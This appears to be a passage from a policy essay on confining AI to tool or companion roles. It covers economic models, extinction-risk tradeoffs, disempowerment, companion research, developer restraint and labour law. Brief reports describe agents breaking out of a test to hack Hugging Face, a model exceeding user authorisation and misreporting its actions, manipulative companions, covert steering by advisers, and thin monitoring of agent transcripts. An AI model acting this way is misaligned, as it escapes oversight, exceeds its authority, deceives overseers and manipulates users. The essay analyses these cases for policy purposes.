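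Workers would not automatically share in the gain. Before the agents arrive, workers receive $67 of the $100 and owners of capital receive $33. Afterwards, output rises by 59% to $159, and workers, owners of agents and owners of other capital each receive $53, so the wage falls by 21%. The wage recovers fully only if investors also double the capital stock.

Agents also speed up growth by doing research. In Tool World, AI makes each researcher 10% to 90% more productive, so 1,000 researchers do the work of at most 1,900. In Agent World, one agent can do the work of up to 20 researchers, and the number of agents grows as compute gets cheaper and the economy invests more in it. Ideas become harder to find as knowledge accumulates, but a research workforce that keeps multiplying can make up for that.

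Nobody knows most of these quantities, so Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges.

| | No further AI | Tool World | Agent World |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average growth per year | 1.8% | 2.0% | 5.8% |
| Median growth per year | 1.8% | 2.0% | 4.6% |
| Average output in 2045 (no further AI = 1) | 1.00 | 1.03 | 3.68 |

Agent World grows faster than Tool World by an average of 3.8 percentage points a year, and by 2.6 points at the median. By 2045 its output is on average about 3.6 times that of Tool World. Tool World grows faster in about 2% of the runs, but only by about 0.1 points a year. In those runs agents are inefficient and compute is scarce.

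After 20 years, an economy growing at 5.8% a year is only about 2.1 times as large as one growing at 2%, so a gap of 3.8 points a year doesn't fully explain why one economy ends up 3.6 times as large as the other. The rest comes from a few runs with explosive growth. Suppose agents add 2.3 points a year in nine runs and 17.3 points in a tenth, for an average of 3.8. After 20 years, the first nine economies are about 1.6 times as large as Tool World and the tenth is 23 times as large, so the average ratio is 3.7.

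The median is therefore a better guide to what confinement would probably cost, if the model is right. With a gap of 2.6 points, Agent World's economy is about 1.65 times as large as Tool World's after 20 years, so Tool World's output in 2045 is roughly 40% lower than it could have been. That output would still be almost 50% higher than in 2025.

Sytsma describes Agent World's advantage as an upper bound. The model assumes that developers have made agents safe, that agents are perfect substitutes for people, and that the transition costs nothing. If agents and people complemented each other, the number of people would still limit growth and Agent World's advantage would shrink. The model also omits unemployment, political backlash and any explicit limit on electricity.

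The model also understates how much tools could raise output, because AI in Tool World raises output only by helping researchers. It doesn't directly help other workers, such as nurses or accountants. If tools let every worker get 20% more done, the first equation implies about 13% more output, far more than the 3% that Tool World gains from AI by 2045.

Letting agents do only some of the research might not recover much of the loss. Growth improved only slightly in runs where agents made up less than a quarter of the research workforce, while in runs where they made up more than 90%, it was over 15 percentage points a year faster by 2045. But agents' cost and productivity also varied between runs, so this comparison can't show what would happen if a government capped their share.

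### What restraint would have to be worth

Tool World could still be the better choice if it had other benefits, such as safety. Sytsma estimates that these benefits would have to be worth 1.2 to 2.8 times annual GDP, as a single sum in 2025. At the study's discount rate of 8%, that equals 12% to 29% of 2025 GDP every year for 20 years.

This price seems low next to an economy 3.6 times as large because most of the extra output arrives late. At a discount rate of 8%, a dollar in 2045 is worth only 21 cents in 2025. If the difference in growth continued after 2045, the price would rise to between 2.4 and 7.7 times GDP.

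The lowest figure applies to a planner who is very averse to risk. Agents never cause a disaster in this calculation, so the only risk is that the boom turns out to be small. A very risk-averse planner gives little weight to the few runs with enormous booms, and so would give up agents for less.

A temporary limit would cost less. Sytsma puts the value of getting self-replicating agents one year earlier at about 60% of GDP, or 5% for each month. That probably overstates the cost of a delay, because the calculation moves all of the economy's growth forward by a year, including growth that would have happened without agents. Ordinary growth of 2% a year would account for about a third of the 60%.

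### How much danger extra growth can justify

Safety is worth more if people place a high value on their lives. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, values the life of a 40-year-old American at around $10 million. The US produces about $90,000 per person a year, so one life is worth roughly 110 years of output per person. By this measure, confinement would be worth Sytsma's price of 1.2 to 2.8 years of output if it lowered each person's risk of dying in an AI catastrophe by 1.1 to 2.5 percentage points.

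Jones asks how much risk of human extinction is worth taking for faster growth. Suppose AI raises consumption by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. A year of life in the US is worth about $250,000, or six times average consumption, so a 1% chance of losing it is equivalent to losing 6% of consumption. That is less than the 10% gain, so it makes sense to keep using AI. At a risk of 2% a year, the loss is 12%, and it makes sense to stop at once.

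As people get richer, they have more to lose and less need for extra consumption. In the case with a 1% annual risk, they should stop using AI when a year of life is worth ten times their annual consumption. How soon that happens depends on the coefficient of risk aversion, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If the coefficient is 1, people should continue using AI for 40 years, until they consume 55 times as much, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction over that period. If it is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57% and a total risk of 4%.

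In a second version of the model, society takes the whole risk at once, when it adopts AI. The table gives the largest risk of extinction worth taking.

| Coefficient of risk aversion | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When the coefficient is 2 or 3, even unlimited consumption justifies little risk, because someone who already has plenty gains little from having more. Better medicine justifies much more risk, since it gives people extra years to enjoy what they have. Jones assumes AI could cut the death rate from 1% a year to 0.5%. In a world of eight billion people, that would mean 40 million fewer deaths a year.

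The loss of new medicines is therefore a much stronger objection to confinement than the loss of income. But Jones compares using AI with not using it, and a confined system could still help find cures. For instance, a program that predicts protein shapes can speed up drug research without running the laboratory.

If the coefficient is 2 and tool AI could halve the death rate without adding extinction risk, Jones's formula implies that moving from tools to agents for 10% growth would be worth an extinction risk of only about 4%, down from 29%. If tools could achieve only half of that reduction in deaths, the figure would be about 18%. The medical case against confinement depends on how many cures only agents could find, and nobody has a good estimate of that.

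Concern for future generations can strengthen the case for or against deploying AI. With unlimited consumption, a coefficient of 2 and no medical progress, giving more weight to the future lowers the acceptable extinction risk from 7.1% to 3.1%, because extinction destroys more of what matters. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises to 91%, because so many future people would live longer.

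That last figure depends on treating a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Jones acknowledges that many people consider extinction worse, which would lower the acceptable risks. He also leaves out the option of waiting until researchers have made AI safer.

### Waiting to learn whether AI is dangerous

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models what society can gain by waiting to adopt a new technology. In the model, the technology raises growth in every industry that adopts it, but it may turn out to be harmful, and some industries will then be unable to give it up. The paper's example is secondary schools, which may be unable to get rid of chatbots even after finding that pupils learn less.

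In their numerical example, there is a 20% chance that the technology is harmful. If it is, the harm takes 20 years to appear on average, and half of the industries using the technology by then cannot stop using it. Each year without harm lowers the chance that the technology is harmful, from 20% at the start to about 8% after 20 years and about 3% after 40.

Industries should therefore adopt the new technology gradually, starting with those where it could do the least damage. Suppose the new technology improves by 2.6% a year and the old one by 2%. The formula implies that an industry should wait about 18 years if the potential damage equals its output, and about 35 years if the damage is three times its output. Full adoption would take a little over 40 years.

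If the new technology instead improves by 3.8% a year, the safest industries should adopt it after only about nine years, but the most dangerous should wait almost 60. A more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. Faster growth also makes the distant future more valuable compared with the next few years, so a short delay matters less. When the potential damage is small, faster improvement justifies faster adoption.

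These waits are long partly because the two technologies are equally productive at first, so society loses almost nothing by waiting. It would lose more by keeping out agents that already did a job at a third of a person's cost.

In the model, society also learns at the same rate whether or not anyone uses the technology. In practice, people may discover many of AI's faults only by using it, in which case a complete ban would delay those discoveries. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that this could justify trials in a few industries.

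Without regulation, firms adopt AI too early because they bear only part of the damage it causes. They may also adopt it in the wrong order. A social media company could profit from AI-generated disinformation that harms democracy, so it might adopt AI sooner than a firm whose mistakes would hurt mainly itself. A single tax on all AI use would slow both firms but could not change which of them adopts first. Acemoglu and Lensman find that a government can improve on this by barring AI from the most dangerous industries until the risk is low enough.

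Such a ban is a form of confinement, but it is narrower than a rule that keeps AI out of all paid work. It targets industries by the harm AI could do there, so it might bar AI from running power stations but allow it to do bookkeeping. It also ends if the danger doesn't appear.

### What people's work protects

Keeping AI out of paid work would also protect the influence people have because others need their work. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because they need people in order to function. Employers have to listen to workers who can strike, firms need customers with wages to spend, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI can fill these roles, people lose that leverage, even if no AI system ever rebels against its owners.

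Some writers call one form of this danger the "intelligence curse", by analogy with countries that are rich in oil but neglect their people. Suppose a government spends $150,000 educating a child, who then pays $300,000 more in tax as an adult. If AI takes most of the well-paid work and the extra tax falls to $50,000, the government loses $100,000 on each child and needs another reason to pay for schools.

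Elections could give a government a reason to look after its citizens even if it no longer depended on their work. Norway has invested its oil revenue for the benefit of its citizens, and democracies spend heavily on pensioners, who vote but mostly do no paid work. Kulveit and colleagues accept that elections help but suspect that governments' dependence on their citizens matters more. Spending on pensioners doesn't settle the question, because the governments that support them still depend on everyone else's work.

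A basic income could replace lost wages but not the leverage workers get from being able to strike, since someone who lives on a government payment has no work to withhold. Keeping AI out of paid work would preserve both. This seems to me the best argument for keeping out even perfectly safe AI, because neither better engineering nor higher benefits would restore that leverage.

However, the argument is much less certain than the loss of output. Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose influence but do not estimate how likely this is. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress came in bursts, or a serious accident set it back, people would have more time to respond while employers and governments still needed them.

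Keeping AI out of paid work might also protect less of workers' influence than it seems to. If everyone knows that AI could do a job and only a law prevents it, workers who strike risk pushing their employer to campaign against the law. Their leverage would then depend as much on voters' support for the law as on their own work.

### Who would bear the cost

Slower growth hurts poor people most. In Jones's model with a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, a year of life is worth six times annual consumption to an average American, but only two and a half times their own annual consumption to someone who consumes half as much. If AI raises consumption by 10% a year with a 2% annual risk of extinction, the risk is equivalent to losing 12% of consumption for the average American and 5% for the poorer person, so the average American should want to stop and the poorer person should want to continue.

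That assumes the growth reaches the poorer person. In the earlier case with one agent per worker, output rose by 59% but wages fell. Someone who lives on wages and owns no shares might bear the risk while others receive the gains, unless the government redistributes them.

The cost also depends on whether all countries accept the same limits. Sytsma's model has only one economy, but its average growth rates can illustrate what happens if two countries start with equal output and only one lets AI agents work. After 20 years, the country without agents would see its share of their combined output fall from 50% to about 32%. It could still import new medicines and cheaper goods, but the other country would earn the profits and could afford a much larger army.

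The country that held back would also get less safety for its money, since an AI catastrophe that began elsewhere might still reach it. If a joint limit would cut the risk from 5% to 1% but acting alone would cut it only to 4%, the country pays the full price for a reduction of one percentage point, slightly less than the minimum that would justify Sytsma's price. The case for confinement is therefore far weaker for one country than for a group that can enforce a common limit.

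### Is companionship the safer role?

A rule that allowed only AI companions would keep AI away from payments, machinery and most jobs. It would also leave the most capable systems in daily contact with people who trust them, which several studies suggest has its own risks.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 2,028 British adults talked to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers made the model warmer or colder by adjusting its internal activity. The warm versions behaved as if they wanted a relationship, for instance by joking, expressing feelings and claiming to have had their own experiences.

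At first, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth conversation the gap had shrunk to four points. People felt sadder about saying goodbye to the warm versions, by about six points on average, and this sadness grew over the month. The four weeks of conversation had no discernible benefit for their psychological or social health. Kirk and colleagues compare this pattern to the way people can keep wanting something they enjoy less and less.

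Evidence from real companion apps covers a longer period but is weaker on cause and effect. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who used the app more intensively spent less time with others in person and reported lower well-being.

The difference was very small. Someone whose use was one standard deviation above average spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with other people, which was associated with about 0.02 standard deviations lower well-being. Zhang and colleagues controlled for how people had felt a year earlier, but they measured time with others and well-being in the same survey, so some people may have stayed at home because they felt worse.

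AI companions can also ease loneliness. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites experiments in which talking to one helped for a while, about as much as talking to a human stranger. In another study, however, texting an AI every day reduced loneliness less than texting a randomly chosen person.

Dependence matters more if somebody can exploit it. In interviews for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), one user described an AI companion that repeatedly asked her whether she really loved him. Another user's parents did not want her to go to a concert, and her companion suggested they might not understand how much it meant to her. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a companion app that used people's romantic attachment to sell services and collect personal data.

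The same overview argues that developers can avoid such manipulation, since at least one companion app, Flourish, does not use it. But keeping AI out of paid work would give them more reason to try it. A developer that can sell software to employers doesn't need lonely people to stay subscribed. If companionship were the only product it could legally sell, all of its revenue would depend on keeping users talking or making them reluctant to leave. Character.AI's losses show that the temptation could be strong.

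Limiting AI to companionship also wouldn't remove the danger of losing control of it. A companion that cannot send a payment can still ask its user to send one. If an app with 12 million users could persuade 1% of them to act on its behalf, that would be 120,000 people. Kulveit and colleagues count AI partners, advisers and therapists among the ways people could lose influence over their culture, so confining AI to those roles would protect people's leverage at work but not their independence of mind.

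Advisers can have a similar influence without any emotional bond. In an experiment in *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), an AI that tailored its arguments to a person's circumstances changed people's decisions but not their ratings of it. Users may therefore not notice an adviser steering them, and a developer that checks only how much users like or trust the adviser could miss the steering too.

Companions are also hard to separate from other AI products. In a survey before the British trial, a third of participants said they had used AI for company or emotional support in the past year. Most of them had used general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT, and only 5% had used a product made for companionship. A law that licensed companion apps and banned everything else would force most of these people to switch to products designed to form relationships.

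A narrow tool is probably safer than a companion or a general adviser. A system that only marks suspicious areas on X-rays has no information about the radiologist's marriage or money worries and has few ways to influence anyone. A rule that allowed only companions would ban this tool because it does paid work, but would let a far more capable system talk to the same radiologist for two hours every evening.

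## Can limits on AI's roles hold against the incentives?

A limit on what AI may do is easier to keep when few people would profit from breaking it and others would notice if they did. Developers, workers and governments have all set limits, and their chances of keeping them differ widely.

### Developers that hold models back

Leading developers delayed or withheld several models in 2026, but none did so to protect jobs. On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had "critical" cyberattack abilities. It expanded its tests and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The journalist Deepa Seetharaman reported on 1 September that OpenAI had also paused much of its model development for two weeks, after its agents broke out of a test and hacked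 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

These pauses were short. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the August warning. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reported that the company initially limited the model to businesses so that they could fix their security flaws. Employers therefore got access before the general public.

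OpenAI then cancelled the October release of its next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model went beyond what users had authorised and did not always tell them accurately what it had done, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*. An employer would object to the same faults in a human worker, so some of this restraint is ordinary quality control. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, according to Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195*.

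OpenAI gave up a companion product more readily. Business Today (2026) reported that in March the company indefinitely shelved an erotic chatbot because employees and investors worried about emotional dependence and about children seeing explicit material, and that it returned to its core products.

Anthropic's restraint in November is a better test, because no incident forced it. The company delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it needed the time to improve security and alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend). Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company also paused model launches and will wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to improve later ones. Anthropic has now slowed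 down slightly on its own, although a month earlier Mowshowitz had read its share prospectus as saying that it would not.

The effect of a delay depends on what researchers do in the meantime. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because research continues. The 14-day wait would have a larger effect if the company keeps it up, because it applies to every new model and researchers can't use the model to speed up work on the next one during the wait. Lifland expects it to delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which would delay the automation of AI research by about two months and of white-collar work by three and a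 half to five months. All of these estimates come from one forecasting model and have wide margins of error.

Everyone can see when a developer releases a model it had promised to withhold, but only staff and any outside evaluators working inside the company could see it break a 14-day wait. The staff own shares, so they have a financial reason not to report it.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that restraint can spread through hiring. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he finds that those companies then take more interest in the practice. He also accepts that commercial competition discourages restraint. Hiring could plausibly spread an inexpensive practice such as publishing safety tests, but I doubt it would persuade a rival to give up months of sales.

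### Models that stay inside the company

Some employees of Anthropic and OpenAI think the companies should stop releasing their strongest models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) describes a debate in both companies over whether to keep future models for internal use only and whether to train new ones at all. Several employees feared that executives would put profits before safety.

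A model kept internal can still do paid work, because AI developers are employers too. 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), a Chinese news item about Anthropic's amended filing, reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026, and that each engineer added more than 45 times as much code a day over the third quarter as in 2024. The second figure measures volume, so it does not mean that an engineer became 45 times as productive.

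By Anthropic's count, Claude also led 26% of the company's AI R&D work in August, up from under 1% in February (Campbell, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, 2026). "Leads" means that Claude does most of a task from general instructions while a person supervises. Claude did none of the work with full autonomy, but it at least collaborated with a person on more than 90% of it, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). To get these figures, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, had Claude investigate how staff did them, and had a separate copy of Claude grade how much the AI had contributed. A grader that overstated Claude's contribution would raise the 26% figure, but this would explain the increase only if the overstatement had grown much larger since February.

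A developer that withholds its best model from customers loses sales, but it still benefits from using the model in its own research, and its rivals cannot pay for access to it. Limiting a model to internal use is therefore easy to sustain, but it is a poor way to keep AI out of jobs.

AI agents' work is also hard to monitor. Anthropic's monitoring flags about 100,000 transcripts of its agents' work each week, and people review roughly the 50 most serious. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

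Mills describes a compromise in which AI companies keep their most capable systems in-house and sell products built on them for business, science and mathematics. A law firm might then buy finished contracts from a developer instead of renting the model that wrote them, but the junior lawyer who used to draft the contracts would be no better off.

### How long one firm's restraint lasts

Employers who cannot get one developer's model will look for another. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long they would wait for a comparable one they could download. For each open-weight model, he found when a model for sale had first reached the same score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177.

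This gap grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model. Kimi's was only 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives two other estimates, both of about four months.

A withheld model may be ahead of everything on sale, so the wait for a downloadable equal is roughly

wait = lead over models on sale + open-weight gap.

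If a developer holds back a model that is three months ahead of the market, employers could download one as good after about six months, or rent one sooner if a rival caught up. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. One firm's restraint therefore delays employers' access by a few months, and restraint by every leading US firm might delay it by up to a year.

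The true wait could be longer because developers of open models can train them on the answers of models for sale, but not on those of a withheld model. An index score may also overstate how well a model does real work.

Employers don't need the best model to replace people. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that open models can already do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's revenue. Mozilla estimates that the best closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open ones can. At that ratio, if a closed model succeeds on half of 12-hour tasks, an open one has the same success rate on tasks of about seven hours. An employer with only the open model would be unable to automate some of the longest tasks but would keep most of the savings.

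Open weights also prevent outside oversight. A developer can see what customers do with a rented model and can close their accounts, but when a firm runs a downloaded model on its own computers, nobody outside the firm can see how it is used. Mozilla notes that Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

### Contracts and licences

Workers have a reason to notice when AI takes over their tasks, and some can stop production if it does. The Writers Guild of America, which represents film and television writers, went on strike for 148 days in 2023 and won a three-year contract under which studios may not treat AI output as a writer's work in a way that reduces a person's credit or pay. Studios must also tell writers when material they give them is AI-generated, and they cannot require writers to use AI. A writer may choose to use it if the studio agrees.

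These terms protect writers' pay more than they keep AI out of writing. A writer hired to fix an AI draft would probably notice a breach, since a rewrite pays less than an original script. Nobody in the guild would notice if a studio stopped commissioning some scripts, or if a new company made films with AI and employed no guild members.

Dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts came closer to confining automation. After a three-day strike in October 2024, the International Longshoremen's Association won a six-year contract that raises wages by 62% and bars fully automated equipment. Employers can add semi-automated cranes if they also add a job for each one. Anyone at the port can see if a crane is working with nobody in charge of it. Employers also had good reason to settle, because a closed port costs shippers so much.

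Few workers have that much leverage. Only about 6% of US private-sector employees belong to a union. Union contracts also have to be renegotiated when they expire, and by then employers may need the workers less.

Licensing covers more people, roughly a fifth of US workers. A 2025 Illinois law forbids AI to conduct therapy or make treatment decisions, though licensed therapists can use it for administrative work. At least one AI therapy app, Ash, responded by blocking users in the state. The maximum fine is $10,000 per violation. In the earlier example, a session with a therapist cost $150 and an equally good AI session cost $10, so the patient and the provider together gain $140 from each illegal AI session. If each session counts as a violation, the maximum fine outweighs that gain only when the state catches more than about one session in 70.

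A chatbot can offer comfort without calling it therapy, because the law exempts self-help material and neither the company nor the user has a reason to report the other. Licensing boards can more easily act when a chatbot claims a false title. *Explaining companion chatbot* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Pennsylvania's State Board of Medicine sued Character Technologies in May 2026 over a character that posed as a licensed psychiatrist.

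A rule can also keep a person in a job while the machine does the work. Since 2025, California has barred health insurers from refusing care as medically unnecessary unless a licensed clinician, not an algorithm alone, makes the decision. How much this protects patients depends on how long the clinician spends on each case. In 2023, ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months with the help of a computer system, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Reviews that short cost the insurer almost nothing, and an outsider would need the system's logs to know that the doctor had barely looked at the claim.

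### Laws on companions and laws on jobs

Lawmakers have written rules specifically for companions, whereas most rules about AI in jobs cover a single profession or employer.

| Rule | What it restricts | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 (signed 2025) | Companions must follow a protocol for suicidal users and remind children to take breaks | Adults' use of companions; customer-service bots |
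| New York's companion law (in force since November 2025) | Companions must respond to signs of self-harm and remind users that they are not human | Adults' use of companions; tools marketed for efficiency |
| China's rules on human-like AI (in force since July 2026) | Providers may not aim to make users dependent or offer virtual partners to children | Virtual partners for adults |
| Illinois' therapy law (2025) | AI may not conduct therapy | Administrative help; self-help material |
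| New York's law on state agencies (2024) | Agencies may not use automated systems to displace their staff | Private employers |

虎嗅网's *字节最赚钱的AI，竟然不是豆包？* (2026), a Chinese article on companion apps, describes China's rules. These go furthest because they bar AI from an entire role with one group of users. The two American companion laws allow AI companions but regulate how they behave.

Rijo points out that under the American laws, a system's function decides whether it counts as a companion, and that both states exempt customer-service bots and systems sold for efficiency. A developer can therefore avoid these rules by selling its system for work. The laws may also miss much of the companionship that people get from general-purpose assistants.

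Attempts to restrict AI in ordinary jobs have had less success. California's legislature passed bills in 2023 and 2024 that would have kept a human safety operator in heavy self-driving trucks, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both. Chinese workers have some protection once they have been replaced. In a case that Beijing's labour authorities published in December 2025, an arbitration panel ruled that a company had unlawfully dismissed a man after automating his map-data work, on the grounds that adopting AI was the company's own choice. This protection makes replacing a worker more expensive, but it doesn't stop a company from automating a job that falls vacant, which is how most of the decline in young Americans' employment has come about.

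New laws written for AI limit companionship more than work, but older laws limit work more. An adult in California can talk to an AI companion all day, but no AI there can hold a medical licence or sign a prescription. Unlicensed jobs have little of this protection, and they include much of the office work that AI does best.

Federal law could remove the state limits. Companies that operate nationally would gain from one weak rule in place of fifty, and Congress has considered several proposals to override state AI laws. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that a federal law on frontier AI should set a minimum that states may exceed, but he would let Congress override the states on more routine matters such as child safety, which would include laws on AI companions.

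### Taxes and bans

Governments have shown little interest in taxing automation. The European Parliament rejected a robot tax in 2017. That year, South Korea reduced a tax break for automation equipment, a change often called the first robot tax. In the US, Senator Bernie Sanders's committee staff recommended a robot tax in an October 2025 report.

In May 2025, Amodei suggested a milder version, a tax of about 3% on the revenue from AI models. In the earlier example of the four-hour task, each accepted result used $10 of compute and saved the employer $170, so the tax would add 30 cents to the cost. It could raise money for displaced workers, as Amodei intended, but it would have to be about 1,700% to cancel the employer's $170 saving.

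US taxes currently favour automation over labour. *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020) estimates that the US taxes labour at an effective rate of more than 25%, compared with about 5% for software and equipment after the 2017 tax cuts. Narrowing that gap would weaken the incentive to automate without requiring anyone to count automated tasks, which is the hardest part of enforcing an automation tax.

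Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a much stronger measure, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). Congress has not passed it. The bill restricts which AI systems may exist more than which jobs they may do, so any system that stayed legal could still replace a bookkeeper. In November Casar gave priority to a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI, which would keep AI out of the kind of paid work its developers value most.

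A ban on development is easier to enforce in one respect than a rule for employers, because only a few companies can train frontier models and regulators know who they are. But those companies would also gain the most by evading the ban, and they could move the work abroad.

### Is full automation inevitable?

Barnett and colleagues at Mechanize think all limits on AI's roles will eventually fail. They argue that people have little control over which technologies they end up with. Inventors working separately have often produced the same device at nearly the same time, and civilisations with no contact each developed farming, cities and writing. They expect that if one society declines a technology as useful as full automation, others will adopt it and pull ahead.

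Simultaneous invention is good evidence that nobody can keep an idea from being discovered for long, but it is much weaker evidence that the idea will be used. For example, many countries know how to build a nuclear reactor, but most of them don't have one.

In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace argues that economic value alone does not make a technology unstoppable. She lists valuable technologies that societies chose to restrict or not to pursue, including nuclear power, human cloning, gene drives and geoengineering. She also notes that US regulators barred human trials of vaccines against group A streptococcus from the 1970s to the 2000s, though the bacterium was killing about half a million people a year.

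Barnett and colleagues would answer that these technologies had substitutes or paid off slowly, as they say of nuclear power and cloning. The distinction is fair but easy to apply after the fact, because almost any abandoned technology has some substitute. Tools that assist people are a substitute for AI agents, too. It is unclear whether they are a close enough one, though RAND's estimate of the output lost without agents suggests they are not.

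Two historical cases help show when a limit holds. Germany decided to abandon nuclear power and closed its last three reactors in April 2023. The US banned the sale of alcohol from 1920 to 1933.

| | German nuclear power | Alcohol under Prohibition | AI in paid work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from breaking the limit | Large for a utility | Large for each seller | $170 a task in the earlier example |
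| Visibility | Nobody can hide a reactor | Easy to hide a still or a bar | Easy to see a data centre, hard to see software in an office |
| Number of actors | Four utilities | Thousands of sellers, millions of drinkers | A few frontier developers, millions of employers |

Germany's limit on nuclear power held even though it was expensive. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (2019) put the cost at about $12 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by pollution from the fossil-fuel plants that replaced the reactors. The profit from running a reactor mattered little because no utility could run one secretly. France kept its reactors, but Germany's limit did not depend on France adopting the same one.

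Prohibition had the opposite conditions, but it did not fail completely. Miron and Zwiebel (1991), in *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition*, estimate that drinking fell to about 30% of its pre-Prohibition level and then recovered to 60–70%. A ban on AI in office work might also be only partly obeyed. A bank that keeps records and could lose its licence would probably comply, while a small firm could use a downloaded model for its accounts without getting caught.

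Calling an outcome inevitable also doesn't specify when it will happen. The ban on streptococcus vaccine trials lasted almost 30 years. If limits on AI agents lasted that long, most of today's workers would finish their careers before the final outcome arrived, even if Barnett and colleagues were right about it.

Training AI models is like running reactors in that a few companies do it in enormous buildings, but millions of employers use the models, which makes their use hard to police, as with alcohol. Enforceable limits are therefore likely to fall on chips, data centres and training, and voters have begun to impose some. In the November 2026 elections, 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres went against development, according to *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt* (Cameron, 2026). Most of these voters were worried about issues such as electricity and water, and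 a J.P. Morgan strategist quoted by Cameron notes that earlier efforts to slow construction had been temporary or had struggled to advance.

Limits of this kind leave AI's roles to the market, as would the cap on data centres that Noah Smith prefers. Scarce compute goes to whoever pays most for it, and Anthropic earned more than twice as much per dollar of compute as Character.AI. A cap could therefore slow the loss of jobs, but it would probably reduce the supply of AI companions first.
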